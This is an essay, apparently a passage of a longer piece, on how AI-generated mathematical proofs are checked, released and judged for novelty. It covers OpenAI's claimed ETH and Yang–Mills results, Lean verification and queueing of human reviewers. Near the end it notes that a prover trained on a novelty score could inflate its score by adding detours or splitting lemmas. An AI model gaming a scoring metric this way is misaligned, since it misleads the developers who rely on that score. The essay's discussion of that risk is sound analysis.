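OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained these models either. Lee said the main aim in training the First Proof model was to make its thinking more rigorous, but did not say how OpenAI scored rigour. If a proof checker or a learned grader did the scoring, the model may have learned to avoid mistakes that it would otherwise need a checker to find. That would support the training claim but not the search claim, because the model would be searching on its own after training.

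An automatic check can make a large search worthwhile even if it doesn't guide the search. OpenAI could give a model 4,000 problems, expect it to fail on most, and then use Lean to identify some of the proofs that worked. For more than half of the main results in October, OpenAI published proofs that had not passed Lean's check and left other people to determine which were correct.

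## When people must do the checking

OpenAI's unformalised proofs must be checked by people, and those who can do it are mostly specialists with their own research and teaching to do. Like an automatic verifier, a specialist can check a proof, but this can take weeks of skilled work, the verdict is sometimes wrong, and training a new specialist takes years.

### How mathematicians check a long proof

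A proof's author is normally the first person to check it. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine researchers who began advising AI companies in September, describes the usual norms in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). Authors are expected to understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Mathematicians with important results also give talks and answer questions from colleagues, so several people have often looked for mistakes before a journal publishes the result. When a model writes a proof that the person who prompted it can't follow, no author has checked it, and referees have nobody to question except perhaps the model.

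A good reader checks some parts of a proof more closely than others. One early test is whether the argument would also prove something false. A supposed proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that never uses the condition *n* > 2 must be wrong, because it would also rule out 3² + 4² = 5². A reader can reject it in minutes without finding the faulty line. If the argument passes this test, the reader looks for the step that nobody had managed before, checks it closely, and leaves the routine calculations for last.

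A serious error can go unnoticed until after a proof is announced. Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Six referees divided the manuscript between them, and one, Nick Katz, kept asking Wiles to explain individual steps. One of those questions exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor got around only in September 1994. Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of balls in three dimensions, relied on large computer calculations. After about four years, the referees said they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations.

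A longer proof takes more time to read and has more places where an error can hide. Suppose each page has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a fatal error, and a careful reader catches 80% of such errors. The chance that at least one remains is then:

| Length | Before anyone reads it | After one reader | After two independent readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pages | 2% | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| 1,147 pages | 68% | 20% | 4.5% |

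Real readers are not fully independent, since both may skim the same step because it looks obvious.

Structure can reduce the work of checking a proof. If the proof consists of lemmas with exact statements, ten people can check one each while somebody else checks that the lemmas imply the theorem. But when an argument keeps depending on choices made 300 pages earlier, every reader has to keep track of all of it. Familiar methods also help, because specialists already know where they tend to fail. Readers also need a reason to care. The unit-distance disproof was short, used a construction that some specialists knew, and settled a famous question, so it soon had readers.

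### When proofs arrive faster than readers

Suppose the specialists in one field have a combined 3,000 hours a year for checking other people's proofs. Reading a correct proof takes 40 hours on average. A wrong one takes 15, because the reader can stop at the first fatal error. If 10% of proofs are correct, the average check takes 17.5 hours and the field can check 171 proofs a year. If 90% are correct, the average check takes 37.5 hours and the field can check only 80.

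With 200 new proofs a year, the backlog grows by 29 a year in the first case and by 120 in the second. So better proofs can make the backlog grow faster, though readers get more correct proofs for their time (72 a year instead of 17).

Delays also build up before the readers reach full capacity. In the standard queueing model with one reader and randomly timed arrivals, a proof waits, on average, as long as one reading takes if the reader is busy half the time, and nine times as long if the reader is busy 90% of the time.

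In the past, the same people wrote and read proofs, so proofs couldn't be produced much faster than they could be read. OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August, and by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. That averages more than four a day. Nine mathematicians signed the paper on the unit-distance disproof, and at nine readers per result, 100 results would need 900 readers.

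Not every proof needs a careful reader. Many papers by human authors have had hardly any careful readers since they were refereed, and a backlog of results that nobody needs does little harm. But someone has to read at least the statement of a result to know whether anyone needs it.

### Local smoothing and Kakeya: published at once

On 26 October, OpenAI announced results in mathematics, computer science and physics, and released each in a different way. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* quotes the company as saying it did not yet know which would be most useful.

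OpenAI published a manuscript that claims to prove Sogge's local smoothing conjecture for the wave equation in every dimension, and left other researchers to check and explain the mathematics. A wave can focus at one moment, as ripples from the edge of a round pond do when they meet in the middle. The conjecture concerns how much smoother a wave must be on average over a stretch of time than at its worst moment.

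According to OpenAI, this also proves Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction. In the plane, such a set can have zero area, but the conjecture is that its dimension (in a sense that allows fractions) always equals that of the space around it. Mathematicians had proved this only for spaces of up to three dimensions. Kakeya sets are relevant to waves because a wave can be built from narrow beams travelling in different directions. If the beams overlapped too much, the wave would be more concentrated than local smoothing allows.

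Press reports of the announcement mention Lean proofs for the computer science and physics results but not for this one. If it has no Lean proof, its acceptance depends entirely on whoever chooses to read the manuscript.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis: published with an expert group

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a list of conditions can each be set to true or false so that every condition holds. A typical condition is "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices. Some algorithms are faster than trying them all, but their running times still grow exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi helped to propose in 1999, is that exponential growth is unavoidable: for some constant *c* > 0, no algorithm solves every case within 2^(*cn*) steps.

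UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes a manuscript in which OpenAI claims an algorithm that does better than this for every *c* and also counts the solutions exactly in polynomial memory. An illustrative running time of this kind is 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*). Its exponent is a tenth of *n* with 1,024 variables and a twentieth with about a million, and the fraction eventually falls below any fixed *c*. The running time still isn't polynomial, so the result would leave P versus NP open.

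Hundreds of papers use ETH to argue that other problems are hard. They show that a fast algorithm for one of these problems would give a fast one for 3-SAT, then conclude from ETH that no such algorithm exists. If ETH is false, the link between the two problems still holds, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Paturi may have had this in mind when he said that research built around ETH will not disappear, a remark reported in The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*.

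Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found the proof on 16 October and that OpenAI verified it in Lean the next day. OpenAI published both the proof and the Lean version. No outside expert had confirmed the result when OpenAI announced it. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead an independent group to examine and explain both versions, but warned that nobody should take their participation as certification. They also asked for all the raw data, which OpenAI agreed to publish.

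The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but one that is still enough to refute ETH, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. An error in the paper's stronger bound would therefore not necessarily invalidate the disproof. Experts still need to confirm that the Lean code defines "algorithm" and "running time" in the ordinary way. For example, a definition that let a computer multiply numbers of any size in one step would make some very hard problems look easy. Anthropic has also announced a disproof of ETH, and an independent second proof would make an outright mistake less likely.

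### Yang–Mills: withheld for a month

Yang–Mills theory is the framework physicists use for the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces. Its predictions agree extremely well with experiment, but nobody had shown, without making approximations, that it is consistent. Solving the Millennium Prize problem requires this existence proof and a proof that the theory has a *mass gap*, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

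OpenAI claimed to have proved existence for Yang–Mills theory, but not the mass gap. It also claimed existence proofs for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and the strong force, and for "a unified completion of the Standard Model". In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, Woit (2026), a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, quotes OpenAI as saying that its models produced a written proof for Yang–Mills on 9 September and that the company finished the Lean version on 16 October.

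Five physicists led by David Gross received the 1,147-page manuscript and kept it private because they first wanted to be convinced it was correct. On 10 November they declared themselves satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, and they published the roughly one million lines of Lean code. They still withheld the written proof, saying "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

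Woit reports in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that they released the manuscript too, after about a month of controversy. He describes their assessments of the chromodynamics and unified-theory parts as highly incomplete.

Woit also disputes that the Lean theorem answers the first half of the official question. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he notes that the official description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes proofs of "weak existence" unless they also establish properties of the resulting theory. Physicists approximate the theory on a grid of points and make the grid finer and finer. A compactness argument shows that some selection of these approximations approaches a limit, but it may establish little about that limit.

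The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … poses the same difficulty. A general theorem guarantees that some selection of its terms converges, but one selection converges to 1 and another to −1. For a physical theory, a proof must also rule out a limit in which the particles never interact.

On the other side, Jaffe is one of the five physicists who approved the result, and Witten calls it a "very important milestone". But a proof can be a milestone without meeting the prize conditions. Lean can't settle whether this one meets them, because people disagree about which theorem the problem requires. Woit's objection to the claimed completion of the Standard Model is simpler. The theory has no Higgs field, which gives particles their masses in the Standard Model.

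### Who should see a proof first

OpenAI approached some of AGMAI's members about forming an advisory board, but they set up an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study instead. Hairer (2026) says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that restricts their public statements.

AGMAI asked mathematicians how companies should release results and received over 600 replies. It first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. If a company runs such tests anyway and gets a proof that nobody understands, AGMAI wants the company to find and cite earlier versions of the proof's ideas, and to have a model rewrite the proof like an ordinary paper. It also wants the company to put the proof in a repository that no AI company controls, formalise it as far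 as possible, and publish the prompts, the estimated cost and the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve. The company would also fund efforts to understand the proof, with existing non-profit institutions deciding who gets the money.

Much of this advice would move work from the reader to the company. A mathematician can check a paper with precise statements and proper references much faster than raw output.

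The day before the October announcement, AGMAI advised companies against giving selected people priority access. According to UA.News, its reasons were that the chosen experts get a head start on follow-up research, that their names make the claim look better before they have confirmed it, and that the company may choose people who are likely to be sympathetic. In *Getting Access*, Woit passes on a rumour that a small group of American theorists was arranging preferred access to the leading companies' models. He also says that one physics workshop held panels for academics only, because many participants feared that company staff would take their ideas and develop them with better models.

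The physicists reply that OpenAI brought them an important claim they hadn't expected or asked for, so they had a responsibility to check it before distributing it. Someone has to read a proof first, and a few experts could save hundreds of others from studying a faulty one. OpenAI's experts are unpaid volunteers, free to publish their conclusions. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* adds that they get credit for the explanations they write, while OpenAI seeks no academic credit for its models. That credit is some reward for slow work that few people would otherwise do.

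These are good reasons to organise an expert group, but not to keep the proof secret after publicising the claim. For two weeks, outsiders had neither the Lean code nor the manuscript, so they could not challenge what OpenAI had announced. The ETH group can do the same work in public. Secrecy also achieved little once the Lean code was out. Woit reports that within hours, other groups were using AI agents to derive written explanations from it.

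The Association for Human Mathematics, an American organisation with 752 members, does not want to take part in the checking. On 8 October, two days after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, it urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* quotes its complaint that nobody in the field had asked for the work. A widespread boycott would leave even fewer readers for the backlog, but it would give OpenAI less reason to release proofs that nobody has read.

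### Reviewing code

Programmers have a similar queue. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a shared program, which another programmer usually reviews before the team accepts it. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests was 2.09 times its baseline. If reviewers were already fully occupied and their hours did not change, they could spend only 48% as long on each request, or review only 48% of the requests at their old pace.

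Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. At the upper figure, each release takes more than twice as much activity as before. Slow review could explain this, but so could the time it takes to decide what to build, and some of the extra activity may be trivial. These totals aren't enough to tell the explanations apart.

Software teams have an advantage over mathematicians because they can run tests and release a change to a few users before everyone else. If something breaks, they can usually undo the change. A false theorem is harder to undo once other papers depend on it.

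### What a formal check leaves for people

Formal checking shortened the review of the Yang–Mills result. At two hours a page, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to read the manuscript. The physicists approved the result 15 days after the announcement because they could compare the Lean statement with the problem and let the kernel check the individual steps. Formalisation has delays too, but buying more computing is easier than hiring more specialists.

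If a result can be formalised, checking its steps is largely no longer a bottleneck. People still have to decide whether the theorem is the right one, and the Yang–Mills dispute shows that even experts can disagree about this. They also have to find out where the ideas came from. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Lean doesn't check whether a paper gives proper credit.

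As with the Navier–Stokes proof, the formal result is enough for someone who only needs the theorem. Anyone who wants to adapt the argument has to understand it, and a million lines of Lean are hard to learn from. Impagliazzo would have preferred a person to find the ETH proof and explain the thinking behind it. He worries that people may end up mainly verifying what AI systems discover. Lean can do much of that verification, but it wouldn't provide the explanation he wanted.

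## What would count as a conceptually new proof

Impagliazzo wanted someone to explain the thinking behind the ETH proof, but a correct proof of an important theorem may contain little new thinking. Mathematicians have no agreed test for whether a proof contains new thinking, or even an exact test for whether two proofs are different.

### New theorems, new proofs and new ideas

A new theorem is a statement that nobody had proved before. A new proof may be of a theorem known for centuries. A new idea is a way of thinking that mathematicians did not have before, and it can appear in a new theorem, a new proof, or even a proof that fails.

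A new idea and a new theorem don't always come from the same proof, as the history of the four-colour theorem shows. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that introduced a new way of swapping colours along chains of countries. Percy Heawood found a fatal error in it in 1890, but used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken finally proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with a huge computer calculation, and much of their plan went back to Kempe.

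It can be hard to establish even that a theorem is new. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The Decoder reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, objected at once. On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published work that he had missed. OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake.

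AI literature searches have been useful. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about Erdős problem 339, which looked too easy to be open, and got a reference to a solution. He and Mark Sellke then found solutions to nine more problems. By February 2026, AI tools had helped to move about 100 Erdős problems to the solved list, mostly through literature searches. One answer was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that did not mention Erdős's question. In at least two cases, a model had written an original proof with little human help.

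A claim that a result is new covers everything anyone has written, and no search can fully rule out a single forgotten paper that would refute it.

### When two proofs are the same

While preparing his 1900 list of problems, David Hilbert drafted a 24th problem, which asked for criteria of simplicity in proofs, but left it out. The historian Rüdiger Thiele found it in Hilbert's notebooks about a century later. According to *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015), Hilbert also asked in the draft when two proofs are essentially the same, in the sense that each can be derived from the other.

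Two proofs that there are infinitely many primes show why it is difficult to say what counts as a conceptually new proof. Suppose someone claims that 2, 3 and 5 are the only primes. Euclid multiplies them and adds 1, which gives 31. Dividing 31 by 2, 3 or 5 leaves remainder 1, so any prime factor of 31 (here, 31 itself) is missing from the list. The same method finds a missing prime for any finite list.

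Hillel Furstenberg's 1955 proof that there are infinitely many primes uses topology. Call a set of whole numbers *open* if each member lies on an evenly spaced sequence, infinite in both directions, that stays inside the set. An open set is therefore either empty or infinite. The numbers that aren't multiples of a given prime form an open set, because adding or subtracting the prime never turns one of them into a multiple. The numbers common to two open sets also form an open set. So if there were only finitely many primes, the numbers that are multiples of none of them would form an open set. But the only such numbers are 1 and −1, and an open set can't have exactly two members.

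Most mathematicians would call Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs that there are infinitely many primes very different, since Euclid's uses only arithmetic and Furstenberg's uses topology. But both lead to the same number when applied to the list 2, 3 and 5. In Furstenberg's argument, steps of 2 starting from 1 avoid the multiples of 2, and likewise for 3 and 5. Steps of 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 therefore avoid the multiples of all three, and the first such step leads to 31, which is Euclid's number. Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, ran formal versions of both proofs on 1,024 lists of primes and found that they produce the same missing prime. Whether they count as different proofs depends on whether we compare their concepts or only their calculations.

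*Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs* describes two trivial rules for deciding when two proofs are the same. The first requires only that they prove the same statement, while the second requires their text to be identical. Under the second rule, renaming a variable would create a new proof. Lean's kernel follows the first rule, and it treated every pair of proofs of the same theorem in Nikolaou's study as equal. That is sensible for a program that checks correctness, but it leaves no reason to prove a theorem twice. Mathematicians have found more than 200 proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders of square numbers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* lists why they do this among the questions that philosophers have neglected.

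Logicians have also tried a rule between these extremes. They simplify each proof mechanically, removing detours such as a general lemma that the proof uses only once, and call two proofs the same if the simplified versions match. In a small system Nikolaou built for the purpose, Euclid's proof matched a version that first proves a lemma, but the method failed when he spelled out one step in more detail. In Lean, even the first pair didn't match, because Lean's tactics had built the two proof terms differently.

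### Signs of a new idea

In his early-1990s essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, William Thurston argues that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that counting theorems is a poor way to measure their progress. Rav (1999), in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?*, similarly argues that mathematical knowledge lies in proofs, which contain much more than the theorems that summarise them.

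Thurston was partly defending his own work. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his geometrization conjecture, about the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces, as an example. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they warned that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about inferring what others need from his own experience. But one can accept their warning about rigour and still agree that some correct proofs teach people more than others.

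A new definition is perhaps the easiest sign to recognise. Once mathematicians had defined a group, they could prove facts about permutations, rotations and remainders all at once. But most definitions are useless, such as calling a prime "lonely" if there is no other prime within 50 of it. Thurston wasn't sure that the word "group" gave experts any new insight, though it clearly helped them to communicate. A proof can also introduce a new idea without defining a new object. To prove that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, Georg Cantor constructed a sequence that differs from the first sequence on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on.

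An idea can also come from another field. In her sphere-packing proof, Viazovska used modular forms, a tool from number theory, to build the function that Cohn and Elkies's method needed. Her proof strongly supports treating an unexpected transfer as a sign of novelty. Furstenberg's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a reason for caution, because its use of topology was just as unexpected but led back to the number Euclid used.

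The philosopher Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that a proof explains a theorem if it shows how the result depends on a characteristic property of the objects involved, so that changing the object changes the result. One example is the proof that √2 is not a fraction. If it were, there would be positive whole numbers *a* and *b* with *a*² = 2*b*². The prime 2 appears an even number of times in the factorisation of *a*² but an odd number of times in that of 2*b*², which is impossible. The argument also works for √3 and √5, but it fails for √4, which is the whole number 2.

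For Marc Lange, a proof explains a theorem when some feature of the proof matches whatever is striking about the theorem. For example, if a polynomial with real coefficients has the root 2 + 3*i*, then 2 − 3*i* is also a root. A calculation confirms this, but on Lange's account the explanation is that the rules of arithmetic treat *i* and −*i* alike. Appel and Haken's calculation gives no such reason why four colors are enough, and Thurston thought the controversy over it came from a desire for understanding rather than doubt about the theorem. But explanation is a better guide to a proof's value than to its novelty, since the argument about √2 explains its theorem well and is very old.

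Thurston also observes that a breakthrough usually brings a new way of thinking that works in more than one situation. Cantor's argument fits this well, since Turing adapted it in 1936 for the halting problem. But reuse depends partly on how well people explain an idea. Thurston's early theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, were important, but he wrote them in a style that discouraged newcomers, and graduate students stopped entering the field. He took more trouble to explain his work on geometrization, and eventually sent his notes to about 1,200 people. Reuse also doesn't show that a method is new, since some methods that people reuse constantly, such as mathematical induction, are centuries old.

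Expert surprise comes sooner than evidence of reuse, but it is less reliable. The geometrization conjecture surprised topologists because it went against thirty years of work in their field, and it turned out to be a new way of thinking. But a solution from a forgotten paper can surprise an expert just as much. People may also be surprised by the answer, or by who found it, even when the method is familiar.

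### Erdős problem 1196

The best-documented candidate for a new idea from an AI system concerns *primitive* sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do the numbers from 51 to 100. Each member *a* is given the weight 1/(*a* log *a*), where log is the natural logarithm. In 1966, Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is at least *x*, the sum of the weights exceeds 1 by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as *x* grows. Before 2026, the best upper bound on this sum was about 1.399, proved by Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University.

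In April 2026, Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, got a proof of the conjecture from ChatGPT (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*). *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) developed the method further. Its co-authors include Price, Lichtman and Terence Tao.

One version of the argument treats the whole numbers as a network in which traffic moves from each number to smaller ones. Each route divides the number by a prime or a power of a prime, and its share of the traffic is the logarithm of that prime divided by the logarithm of the number. From 12, about 44% goes to 4 (dividing by 3), 28% to 6 (dividing by 2) and 28% to 3 (dividing by 4). The shares add up to 1 because log 3 + log 2 + log 2 = log 12.

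If the traffic through each number *n* is 1/(*n* log *n*), then the amount that arrives at *n* from its multiples almost exactly equals the amount that leaves. In a primitive set whose members are all at least *x*, no traffic passes through two members, because then one of them would divide the other. All the traffic through the members must later drop below *x*, and the total traffic that drops from *x* or above to below *x* is about 1. The sum of 1/(*n* log *n*) over the set is therefore at most about 1.

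This explains where the 1 in the conjecture comes from, which a long chain of estimates might not have done. The method has also been reused. Alexeev and colleagues used it to prove another conjecture from 1966 (Erdős problem 1217) and a revised form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which researchers had long regarded as a unifying statement. It also gave a shorter proof of a conjecture that Lichtman had already settled. Przemek Chojecki used similar methods with GPT-5.4 to answer problem 858, and Will Sawin and Ofir Gorodetsky found versions for polynomials and permutations. The method hasn't solved problem 143, which replaces whole numbers with real numbers that only approximately avoid dividing one another, so there is no obvious road network.

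Experts were surprised too. Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention". Daniel Litt, who is generally unimpressed by AI results on Erdős problems, called this one "reasonably interesting".

It still has precedents. In 1966, D. Lubell published a short proof of a theorem about families of sets in which no set contains another. In effect, the proof follows a random chain of larger and larger sets, which can meet the family at most once. Work on primitive sets since Erdős's 1935 paper had also used a kind of chain, though only implicitly, in which each step removes the largest prime factor. An argument that relies only on that chain can't prove a bound of 1, because the chain also permits other sets whose totals are about 1.78 times too large.

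There is even a general theorem that if a bound of this kind is true, some random choice of chains must prove it. The new part was therefore the choice of probabilities that make the traffic balance. That is a small addition to describe, but Alexeev and colleagues think that people had overlooked it for ninety years. (Alexeev gives an OpenAI address, so he has an interest in the result, but Lichtman was crediting a method that beat his own bound.)

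### What the other AI proofs owe to earlier work

The unit-distance refutation also consists mostly of known parts. The model's main addition was to let the number fields grow without limit. The result surprised people partly because they believed the conjecture, so their surprise doesn't show that the method was new. Sawin's larger exponent shows that others can build on the argument, but using it on a different problem would be better evidence of a new idea.

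Much of the credit for the Navier–Stokes strategy belongs to two Spanish mathematicians, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his adviser, Diego Córdoba. According to Quanta Magazine, Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 thesis developed a way to study singular flows without computers, when most of the field relied on computer-assisted proofs. He and Córdoba combined infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow in an "infinite cascade" that breaks down. By 2023, they had a singularity for a version of the Euler equations, but the external force was too rough for the Millennium problem. The later proofs by OpenAI and by Buckmaster and Alpöge made the force smooth. Charles Fefferman calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

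Making the force smooth may have needed new ideas of its own. The momentum-carrying pulses in OpenAI's proof rely on an effect that Osborne Reynolds described in turbulent flow in 1895, but this use of it could still be new. Another test is whether the method can prove other results. Extending the proof to Navier–Stokes without an external force would be strong evidence that it contains a widely useful idea, but Scientific American reports that this may be impossible because the force is so central to the approach.

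The ten August results drew complaints about credit. The proof on high-dimensional sphere packing relies on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, but OpenAI presented the argument as its own in its paper. Scientific American quotes Miller as saying that this "points to research misconduct". OpenAI had also announced that nobody had made progress on the main result in these problems for at least a decade, and later corrected the wording. The company said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

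The proof that non-sofic groups exist stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies groups at Cambridge, until he read it as he would a human paper. Its key step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later one, nevertheless called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". A missing citation can make a proof look more original than it is, but restoring the citation doesn't show that the combination was obvious, since both papers had been available for seven years without anyone finding this proof.

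### Recombination and new concepts

Sceptics can point out that AI systems mostly combine known ideas. Castelvecchi writes that they still mainly rehash techniques from the literature, though he treats problem 1196 as an exception. Scientific American attributes the non-sofic result to patience in assembling pieces rather than to a profound intellectual leap.

People also prove theorems by combining existing ideas. Viazovska's proof did this, and few would call it unoriginal. Choosing which ideas to combine can take most of the effort. A mathematician who knows 1,000 techniques could form about 500,000 pairs or 166 million sets of three, nearly all of them useless for any given problem. Litt says that nobody knows what makes a person good at mathematics, or whether people have some "secret sauce" that machines lack.

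The claim that all novelty is recombination is hard to test because it depends on what counts as a piece. Every formal proof combines the same few axioms and rules, so no proof is new if those are the pieces. But Cantor's diagonal argument was more than a recombination if the pieces are whole published methods. When applied to AI systems, the claim is informative only if the pieces are whole methods, and the evidence for that version is mixed.

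In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) objects more specifically that a large part of mathematics is deciding which definitions are worth making, which he thought no system yet did in August 2026. He cites a comparison in which language models' ideas clustered around connecting and synthesising existing work more than those in human papers did. He adds that nothing known prevents a system from proposing its own definitions, but that someone would still have to recognise a good one.

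Problem 1196 is a difficult case for this objection. According to Tao, cited by Castelvecchi, GPT stated its proof in the original language of the problem and left the link with probability implicit. People then described the random process explicitly and called it the von Mangoldt chain. Sawin and Barreto independently found a formula for weights that make the traffic balance exactly. Another random process, which moves continuously through the whole numbers, was implicit in several proofs that Arb Research had generated with GPT-5.4. So the models' arguments contained useful concepts, which people identified and named. A clearer example of concept formation would be a definition that a system proposed and mathematicians adopted because it simplified existing proofs.

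### Whether a program could score novelty

If a program could measure novelty, developers could search for new ideas the way AlphaEvolve searches for better constructions. A proof checker can't measure novelty, because it returns the same result for a copied proof and an original one. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, points out that mathematics aims at understanding as well as true statements, and a proof checker checks only the statements.

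Nikolaou tested 18 measures of the distance between proofs on 19 Lean proofs of three elementary theorems. Two of the best measures compared all the earlier results on which each proof depends. For all three theorems, these two placed rewritten versions of a proof closest to the original and proofs by very different methods furthest away. This was the order he expected, but he relied on his own judgement and recommends asking a panel of mathematicians to check it.

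Even these measures produce significant errors. One proof that there are infinitely many primes just cites Mathlib's theorem, which the library proves by Euclid's method. On a scale where 1 means identical, one measure rated this proof 0.66 similar to a written-out version of Euclid's argument. The same measure gave 0.88 to Christian Goldbach's proof of 1730, which uses a different sequence of numbers. A program that rewarded dissimilarity would therefore have scored the citation higher than Goldbach's different argument.

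Training on such a score would probably make this worse. Nikolaou warns that a prover could raise its score by adding detours, splitting lemmas, or replacing a lemma with an equivalent one from another part of the library. He suggests counting a proof as novel only if it differs from known proofs in several ways at once, which would be harder to exploit. But none of his measures reliably detected the same idea in proofs of different theorems. Most of the AI results that people argue about are new theorems, so a program would have to make this comparison to find which earlier ideas their proofs reuse.

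Reuse may be easier to score. A developer could give a prover a new lemma and measure how many other problems the prover solves, or how much shorter its proofs become, compared with a run without the lemma. The von Mangoldt chain would probably do well, since it solved several problems and shortened a known proof. But an old lemma that was missing from the library could do just as well, and the test would undervalue an idea whose main use is in problems that nobody has posed yet.
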